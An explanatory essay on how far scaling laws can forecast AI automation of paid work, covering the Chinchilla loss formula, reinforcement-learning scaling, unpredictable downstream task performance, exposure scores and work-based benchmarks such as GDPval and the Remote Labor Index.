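# Can scaling laws predict AI progress when data on real task automation is scarce?

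## What a scaling law says and what forecasters ask of it

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of data it learns from, or the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known ones describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and developers use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Forecasters have borrowed them to try to predict when AI will be able to do a given paid task, such as matching a supplier's invoices against a firm's purchase orders, and when firms will use it for that task.

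No scaling law answers this directly. A training budget leads to a change in the economy through four steps, from compute to loss, then to task success, to deployment and to economic output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. More compute lowers the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A model with a lower loss tends to succeed at more tasks in tests, so it matches more of the invoices correctly. Deployment means that the accounts department uses the model in its work. The task is partially automated if a clerk still corrects the model's output, and fully automated if nobody has to. Economic output changes only after deployment, because the department handles more invoices or costs less to run. A scaling law in the usual sense covers the step from compute to loss, and a forecast about invoices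 also needs the other three.

### The formula and a worked example

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model goes through a huge body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats. A loss of zero would require predicting every token correctly with certainty, which no model can do because human text is partly unpredictable.

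Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted this formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^α is a penalty for finite size, because even a perfectly trained network with *N* parameters falls short of the ideal. *B*/*D*^β is a penalty for finite training, because the model takes a limited number of learning steps on a sample of all text. The two penalties add up to the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7,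 α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The formula's shape has a basis in theory, but these numbers were fitted to data. Results for much simpler networks and training methods suggest exponents of about one half, which is higher than the fitted values.

Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so anyone who knows the size of a model and its training data can work out both what it cost and what loss to expect. Take Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its own conclusions, and then a hypothetical successor with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens:

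| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Penalty for size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for training data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Reducible loss (nats per token) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Total loss (nats per token) | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, and another hundredfold would roughly halve it again, but the total loss barely changes. The first increase raises the (geometric) average probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from 14.4% to 16.3%, and the ideal predictor would reach only 18.5%.

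The formula doesn't show whether a difference in loss of that size matters in practice. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a difference of less than 0.06 nats between their losses. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed in March 2022. The scaling law correctly predicted that a smaller model trained on more data would do better, which is impressive for a curve fitted to much smaller runs, but it didn't predict an MMLU score.

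### Where the fit stops

The constants come from a fit to MassiveText, a DeepMind collection of web pages, books, news and code. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, re-examined that fit. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on computer code and on a different web corpus, C4, and found nearly the same rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. But *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit to C4 in which every constant has a different value. A loss of 1.94 on MassiveText therefore doesn't predict the loss on a firm's purchase orders. The training runs also stayed under one pass through the data, so the law doesn't cover models trained many times on the same text.

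The range of compute is a more serious limit. The fixed budgets in the DeepMind study ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chinchilla used about 200 times the top of that range, and the hypothetical successor in the table would use almost 20,000 times as much as the top. The team had only two comparable runs at large scale and noticed some curvature in its results at the high end, which a pure power law does not allow for.

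Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested how well the formula extrapolates on the original data. When they fitted it to runs at all of the fixed compute budgets, it described the losses well, including those of the largest runs. They then fitted it only to the smaller runs and used it to predict the losses of runs with 50 times more compute. The predictions were visibly worse, and they worsened further as the gap in compute widened. One possible reason is that the formula leaves out the noise from training on small batches of text. Their own model of the loss includes that noise and extrapolated well across gaps of up to 1,000 times. But the language models in that test had at most 2 billion parameters, and the largest compute budget was about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's. The step from compute to loss is the best-measured one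 in the chain, and even here a forecast over several orders of magnitude partly depends on the curve keeping its shape.

Developers also have reasons to depart from the optimum that the law describes. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is optimal only in this sense, and that developers who care about the cost of running a model train a small one on far more data than the ratio suggests. Two models with equal training compute can then have different losses, so a forecaster needs to know *N* and *D* separately, and companies do not always publish them.

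### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Everything so far concerns pretraining. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 reasoning model and its successor, o3. RL can still be a small part of total training compute, and for DeepSeek's R1-Zero it took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues does not include RL compute, which is not used to train the model to predict text.

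RL has its own scaling curve. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, most of them on mathematics problems, Khatri and colleagues found that the success rate *R* of a given model on a given set of training problems follows an S-shape:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{k}}$$

Here *C* is the RL compute, *R*₀ the success rate before RL, *R*max a ceiling, *C*mid the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *k* the steepness of the curve. This ceiling depends on the training recipe, whereas the floor that the loss approaches in the pretraining law depends on the text. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a change no one could have predicted from the pretraining loss.

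The curve predicts well within a single training recipe. When the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, it closely matched the success rate over the next 50,000. The team measured that rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, which is a very favorable test, though scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose steadily.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence that pretraining loss still matters. They pretrained small models, of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human chess games and then trained a range of them by RL on chess puzzles, 36 combinations in all. At a given amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss tended to solve more puzzles. The rank correlation between low loss and puzzles solved was 0.93 with little RL and 0.99 with a lot. Models that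 had seen more games also improved faster per unit of RL compute. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

This is evidence against the view that RL has made pretraining laws useless. It also shows why loss alone is no longer enough to predict the success rate, which depends on both quantities. The best mix of the two shifts as the total compute budget grows. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the share that should go to RL rose from 5% to 32%. A chess puzzle has only one right move at each turn, and a program can check it. Shen and colleagues trained and tested each model within a single subject.

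The effects of training are much less predictable across subjects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Even an accurate curve of the reward in mathematics therefore does not show whether the same training made a model better or worse at handling invoices.

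Compute at run time also weakens the link between pretraining loss and task performance. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts at the same problem, without any change to its parameters or pretraining loss. On BoxNet, a task that models rarely solve, the Qwen base model used by Cheng and colleagues solved 3.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 34.0% with 1,024. RL on mathematics raised these figures to 9.9% and 51.0%.

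The higher figures count a problem as solved if any of the 1,024 attempts is right, so they are useful only where something can pick out the right one. A set of tests can easily do this for a program, but it is not obvious what could check a letter to an angry customer. Either way, what a model with a given loss can do now depends on how much RL followed, on which problems, and on how much the user will pay per answer.

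### The case for forecasting from compute

Defenders of compute-based forecasting know most of this and still think forecasts should start with compute. In May 2023, Matthew Barnett set out their view in full in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He measures progress by the labour that AI can automate, and argues that this depends more on the availability of useful compute than on anything else.

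Barnett uses the scaling law to answer the objection that data will run out first. Parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, and compute is proportional to their product, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much data, as in the table above. He allows that a shortage of high-quality data could delay automation of particular tasks.

Better algorithms are harder to account for, because a scaling law describes one training method and researchers keep improving their methods. Forecasters usually handle this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved about every nine months. If that pace held generally, the compute needed would halve four times in three years, so a 10²⁵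 FLOP training run three years after the reference year would count as 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. He warns that progress on one test probably overstates general progress, since some of the improvements work only on that test. He also tentatively suggests that algorithmic progress may depend on compute, because finding better algorithms takes experiments.

Effective compute is convenient because a single number can then drive an entire economic model. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment leads to effective compute, then to automated tasks, and then to output. The paper acknowledges that this simplification reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, ignores that an improvement may help more at some scales than at others, and leaves out the availability and quality of data.

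In the part of his framework most relevant here, Barnett expects performance to become relatively predictable on the most important general measures, at least over short periods. Single abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, but he thinks this happens mostly in narrow, all-or-nothing tasks, such as working out the rule behind a sequence of numbers. Scientific reasoning, like most other intellectual work that anyone would want to automate, can be done more or less well.

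Barnett also argues that work has many complementary parts, so general performance is an average over narrow skills, and jumps in single skills tend to have little effect on it. He cites a 2023 study by David Owen, in which average scores on two broad collections of tests, MMLU and BIG-bench, rose smoothly with scale. Barnett suggests that average performance over all the tasks in the economy may do the same.

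This is a reasonable inference, but it answers a somewhat different question from the one about invoices. An average can rise smoothly while AI becomes able to do the individual tasks in almost any order. A forecast of the average would therefore be more useful to a finance ministry that wants to know how much work AI could do in two years than to an accounts clerk. Barnett also acknowledges that data on how AI is improving is missing for the vast majority of tasks in the economy, so nobody has computed the average that forecasters would need to extend. For this reason, he switches from measured trends to a theoretical model halfway through his essay.

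### The argument for theory

That turn has a general argument behind it. Barnett supplies its opening steps, and Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, also written for Epoch AI, supplies the step about future value. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Scaling laws predict loss.
2. No known law leads from loss to paid work, so somebody has to measure that step.
3. Hardly anybody has measured it.
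4. Most of the economic value that AI will add lies in tasks that it cannot yet do, and for those tasks there is no trend to extend.
5. An estimate of when AI will do them must therefore come from theory, that is, from assumptions about what a task requires.

Premise 3 describes the evidence available when these essays appeared, in May 2023 and March 2025, and new measurements can change it. Erdil noted in 2025 that there were no good benchmarks for remote office work or robotics. He added that a straight line through the poor scores current systems would get on such benchmarks might put success decades or even centuries away, a forecast he considered absurd.

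To support premise 4, he points to models' sudden improvement in mathematics when they began to use more compute at run time, and he expects many such breaks over a decade. He uses "theory" to mean reasoning from factors such as the human brain's computing power, the training data available in a field, and the resources needed to tell a model whether it has done a task well.

Erdil thinks that when AI already does a task with some minimal competence, extending the measured trend often forecasts the pace of improvement more reliably than theory does. He reserves theory for tasks that AI does very badly or not at all.

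## From lower loss to success on a task

Erdil's rule is to extend the measured trend wherever AI already has some competence. This works only if success on a task rises predictably as models improve. Loss falls smoothly with compute, at least over the range that developers have measured. Success on a task often rises less smoothly, partly because of how people score tasks and partly because of what the tasks demand.

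### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a model has to copy a ten-digit invoice number from a scanned page, and the payment system accepts only a perfect copy. If the model gets each digit right half the time, it copies about one number in a thousand correctly. At 70% per digit it gets 3% of the numbers right, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. Accuracy per digit can therefore climb steadily while accuracy on whole numbers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test can miss the early progress, since a model that copies one number in a thousand correctly will most likely score zero on 200 invoices.

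Researchers call an ability emergent when small models perform near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Jason Wei and colleagues documented such abilities in 2022. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors replied that the jumps can come from the scoring rule or from tests with too few questions, rather than from a sudden change in the model.

Later work partly supports both sides. Du and colleagues claimed in 2024 that some abilities become predictable only once pretraining loss falls below a certain threshold. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from this and other evidence that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also allows for both explanations of a sudden transition.

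A sudden jump in success that comes from the scoring method is easier to forecast, provided that someone has recorded partial scores. A forecaster who knows how often models of several sizes get each digit right can extend that trend, then raise the result to the tenth power to estimate how often a larger model will get all ten digits right. All ten have to be right, because nobody can pay an invoice without its full number. If an ability really does appear only below some level of loss, results from smaller models give no such warning.

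### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces through the scoring of twelve widely used tests. The model first assigns a probability to the text of each answer. The scorer then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The model scores a point only if the option with the highest probability is right.

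For each question, the team measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute in five families of open models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong, and scoring the choice as right or wrong lowered the share further. The other tests showed similar patterns.

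The rescaling makes success harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other 0.6 is split evenly among the wrong options, at 0.2 each, but incorrectly if all 0.6 goes to one of them. The pretraining law cannot distinguish these cases, since loss depends only on the probability of the text that actually came next. The probability on the wrong options also tends to rise with compute, and it can vary by orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right one.

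The same thing could happen when a model picks the purchase order that matches an invoice. A better model may assign a higher probability to the right order, but also to a near-duplicate from the previous month.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such shifts do not cancel out over a long test, because a shift between two wrong options affects the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. Giving partial credit with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from a perfect answer, did not restore the lost correlation. They suggest predicting the probability of every option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

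### Tasks of many steps

If a task has *k* steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*ᵏ:

| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
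| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

A small improvement in the per-step success rate, from 99% to 99.5%, raises success on a 100-step task from about 37% to about 61%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time.

Performance on long tasks can therefore improve a lot even as returns in loss diminish. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the total loss only from 1.94 to 1.81, but a small improvement at each step might be enough to make a long task succeed more often than it fails. We can't tell from the loss alone whether the improvement is enough, because the loss measures how well the model predicts the next token of text, not *p*, its success rate on a step of the task.

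The formula makes the strong assumption that steps are independent, so a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at the next. Real mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on half of the jobs, which involve familiar documents, and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half, which involve unfamiliar ones. The average is still 99% per step, but the model now completes 57% of the 100-step jobs. The formula also assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. A check that catches and fixes half of the errors would raise per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5%.

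Success on a task also depends on whether mistakes spread. Suppose an accounts department accepts batches of 100 entries with up to three errors. If the model makes independent mistakes at a rate of 1%, the department will accept about 98% of its batches. But if a wrong exchange rate at an early step spoils every later entry, one mistake is enough to ruin the job. A forecaster who knows the success rate per step also needs to know how the mistakes are related and whether anyone corrects them.

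### Tasks that get worse with scale

Larger models do worse on some tasks, which is called inverse scaling. A model with lower loss is better at predicting what people usually write, but the usual text can be the wrong answer. For instance, many invoices give the customer 30 days to pay, so a model that has learned this pattern more thoroughly might be more likely to misread a contract that allows only 13 days.

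Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that performance on some of these tasks falls at first but recovers as models grow further. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that it would keep falling.

### How often a simple law fits

None of this would matter much to forecasters if such tasks were rare. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to find out how common they are. They re-analysed results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024, from models of different sizes trained on several collections of text and tested on 46 tasks. A downstream scaling law relates success on such a task to the loss, or directly to compute. In the simplest case it has the form

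$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where *x* is the loss on some reference text, *y* is the score on the task, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. If the law holds, plotting the score against the transformed loss gives a straight line. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its results lay close to such a line.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, the score fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or followed an S-curve with a sudden take-off. The paper sets no numerical threshold for a close fit, so the 39% depends partly on judgement. It also counts the S-curves as failures. These look orderly in hindsight, but the flat early part gives no way to predict where the steep part will begin.

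The trends were also fragile, changing with the text used to measure loss. One comparison was between models trained on C4, the web corpus mentioned earlier, and models trained on another collection, RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sentence that best continues a passage, both groups follow the same curve when loss is measured on text from C4, but the C4 models appear much better when it is measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, the same switch reverses which training data looks better.

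Lourie and colleagues then compared ten of the tasks with results from a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, who used a different model design and different question formats. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the score changed direction in the older results but followed a clean trend in the newer ones. The two versions of the test also offered different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the newer results showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

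*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays the same, even across models that differ in size, architecture and tokenizer. A forecaster can therefore expect two models with the same training data and the same loss to perform alike, but can't use this finding to predict the success rate at a loss that no model has yet reached.

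### Forecasts that bypass the average loss

Since then, researchers have got better results by relying less on loss. The usual method had two stages, from compute to a measure such as the log-probability of the right answer, and from there to accuracy. Meta forecast the scores of its Llama 3 models in this way. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, went straight from compute to accuracy. At Apple they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this law to each of twelve tests:

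$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*Q* is accuracy (corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests), *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants specific to the test. The formula produces an S-curve. If multiplying compute by some factor halves −ln *Q*, then repeatedly multiplying it by that factor raises accuracy from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points in the worst case, a set of mathematics word problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law missed by 1.5 points and two versions of the two-stage method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to mistakes in the first stage carrying over into the second.

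These forecasts are good over a fairly short distance, but they depend on conditions that would often not hold for a new kind of work. The team left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, and found the law reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. The law thus works where a model can already do the task a little, which is also where Erdil recommends extrapolation. The mix of training data also has to stay the same. Models trained only on C4 remained at chance on code and mathematics. The team did not test the law on models that had gone through RL.

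Measures closer to the task may allow extrapolation over longer distances. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses task-specific measures that keep changing after the pretraining loss is no longer informative about the task. It tests them on forecasts from the first 80,000 training steps to step 1.4 million, which takes about 18 times as much compute.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict how a language model's accuracy will develop. The network's inputs are the language model's accuracy on a task so far and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

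Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, 44% less than the 3.56 points for logistic (S-shaped) laws fitted to each task. The logistic laws did worse even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

The network can predict results for models larger than those it was trained on. The team tested it on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Its lead over the logistic laws was widest on these unfamiliar models, where the laws' errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones. But the network is given the first 20% of each training run, including scores on the task being predicted, so it can forecast the rest of a run but not the performance of a model that nobody has started to train. The largest test model was also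 much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and all 66 tasks are multiple choice.

Hu and colleagues tested which of the network's inputs improved its predictions. About 90% of the improvement over logistic laws came from using a flexible predictor with the record of past accuracy. The detailed token probabilities accounted for the rest, and the average loss added nothing once past accuracy was included. For a task that someone already tests regularly, past accuracy on that task seems to be the best predictor of future success.

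### Averages and related models

Average performance across many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. Lourie and colleagues re-analysed results on 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues, who had found clearer trends in averages over dozens of tests. Krajewski and colleagues recount that in 2023 OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's mean log pass rate on a set of programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but noted that results on single problems could get worse with scale.

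Averaging helps for two reasons. If forecasts for single tasks are each off by 20 points, and the errors are independent, a forecast of the average over 100 tasks is off by only about 2 points. Averaging also smooths out jumps. If each of the 100 tasks goes from failure to success at a different level of compute, the average rises one point at a time.

Scores on different tests also tend to move together, so a model's results on some tests help to predict its results on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on eight standard tests for 77 models from 21 families. A single factor, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors explained about 97%. They then linked compute to these factors, and the factors to other tasks:

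$$S_m \approx \theta_f \ln C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

*S*ₘ is the short list of factor scores for model *m*, and *C*ₘ is its training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some families gain more ability from the same compute. *E*ₘ is the model's error rate on the new task, and β and α are constants for that task. The second formula is a sigmoid, or S-curve. Finnveden and Owen had earlier fitted this kind of curve with compute as the direct input.

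With this method, Ruan and colleagues predicted several supposedly emergent abilities using results from models weaker than Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over several steps. This was only partly a forecast, because the method needed GPT-4's own scores on the simpler tests. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea to fill gaps in a table of scores for 72 models and 29 tasks, much as an online shop guesses a customer's ratings from those of other customers.

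In a larger, later study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined whether such curves remain valid as training methods change. They gathered results for about 7,000 models that had been through post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning and RL. For each of six tests, they fitted a sigmoid that 98% of the models should score below at a given level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

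The team fitted the ceilings to one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so a forecast from compute alone would have been too low. The check covered only amounts of compute that appear in both periods, so it shows that the curves are fairly stable over time but does not test whether they hold for training runs larger than any so far.

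Little of this helps to forecast a single occupation. An accounts clerk may have ten main tasks. If each task switches from failure to success, the average over them moves in jumps of ten percentage points. The forecast errors are probably not independent, because the tasks involve the same documents and software. Like Barnett's average over the whole economy, the clerk's average would not show which tasks the model can do.

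Scores on related tests could help predict success on a single task, but only after somebody has measured how several models perform on that task. Ruan and colleagues had to fit β and α to results on the task they wanted to predict, and the network of Hu and colleagues requires the early part of an accuracy record. A forecaster would first have to build a test for most of what an accounts clerk does.

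## What is known about AI on paid tasks, and what is missing

A test of the clerk's work would be one part of the dataset that a forecaster needs. The whole dataset would meet these conditions:

- The tasks are a fair sample of what employers pay for, including the dull and the badly specified ones.
- Successive models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.
- The judge is someone who would have to use the result.
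- Every attempt has a recorded cost, including the time a person spent checking it.
- Failures stay in the record, along with what people did to correct them.

For invoices, this could mean setting aside 1,000 from last year and giving the same set to every new model. A clerk would check each match, record how long the checking took, and fix any errors. The corrections matter as much as the success rate because they distinguish partial from full automation. If a model gets 95% of the matches right but nobody can tell which ones, the clerk still has to check all 1,000. None of the main public sources meets all five conditions.

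### Exposure scores

Exposure scores, the oldest of these sources, rate how much AI could affect a task or an occupation. They cover almost every occupation, but nobody has to attempt a task to produce them. Most start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks.

Many researchers derive the score from features of the work. In 2013, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could soon take over entirely, then used nine O*NET skill ratings to extend the answers to other occupations. They put about half of US employment at high risk. Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks within each job instead, and put the share at 9% across OECD countries. In 2019, Webb measured how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with O*NET's task descriptions. Of these methods, only surveys of AI researchers give dates. In a 2018 survey, estimates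 of the share of tasks that AI could do ten years later ranged from 10% to 100%.

The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. On this measure, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. An exposed task may still need a worker, so these figures are not estimates of full automation.

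David Owen and Tamay Besiroglu compared the methods in a 2023 review for Epoch AI. Among the scores designed for AI, the two most closely correlated were one that links AI test results to the abilities a job requires and one that rates how suitable work is for machine learning. Their correlation across occupations was about 0.28, so one explained only 8% of the variance in the other. The other AI-focused scores they compared were uncorrelated. They could not include the scores of Eloundou and colleagues because the data had not been released.

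Owen and Besiroglu lacked the data to tell whether some exposure scores were wrong or whether each captured a different side of exposure. They did find some support for the scores in one study of job advertisements, where firms with more exposed work hired more AI staff and fewer people for the exposed roles. But this held for three scores that barely agree with each other, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Forecasters want to know when AI will raise productivity on a given task by a given percentage, and Owen and Besiroglu concluded that no existing method could predict this.

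*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews what has improved since. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but Frank and colleagues explained 29.8% of the variation in that risk between occupations by combining five older scores. Dominski and Lee rated occupations against AI systems at five stages of capability and compared the results with US employment data. Employment fell in highly exposed occupations between early 2023 and early 2025, but a lot else changed in those two years, so this association can't show that AI was the cause.

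The ratings have not become more stable. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues gave the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* to three newer models, and that the models' average exposure ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. The tasks and rubric were the same, so much of that spread must come from the rater rather than from what AI can do. The ratings differed most for supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

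Economists such as Daron Acemoglu use exposure scores in estimates of growth because the scores cover the whole economy. They are a weak starting point for a forecast about invoices, because they come from reading task descriptions, without having AI attempt the tasks or measuring what the work cost and how much correction it needed.

### Grading finished work

The biggest change since 2023 is that researchers now give models realistic assignments and have people judge the results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built one such test, *GDPval*, at OpenAI. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare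 a quote from a price spreadsheet.

An expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the unlabelled outputs, one of which is by a human professional. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's output beats or ties with the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the first round, 47.6%. The best score had risen to 74% by February 2026, and a few months later OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for that model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures come from OpenAI, which also created the test.

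*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents mostly on past freelance work. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, paid freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork for samples of old projects. Each project has a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished product. An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is accepted.

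The best agent in the first round, Manus, passed 2.5% of the tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July and reports 16.1% for Fable 5, a figure the Center has since revised.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
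|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, of which 220 were used for the first scores | 240 projects |
| Range | 44 occupations | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in first round | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best score in 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

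### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one test and 6% on the other

The pass marks are similar, since both tests ask whether the AI's product is at least as good as a professional's. The length of the work looks like a better explanation, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) suggests it as one reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. But the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Human hours also don't match the order of the scores when a third test, APEX-Agents, is included. Its tasks take bankers, consultants and lawyers only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%. This comparison isn't clean, because the APEX-Agents tasks were refined to make them hard for models.

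The kind of output probably explains more of the difference between the two benchmarks' results. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suits language models. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards visual and audio work because evaluators must be able to inspect the product in a web viewer. It excludes back-end programming for this reason, although current models are good at programming. AI's few early successes on the index included report writing, code for interactive charts, logos and sound effects.

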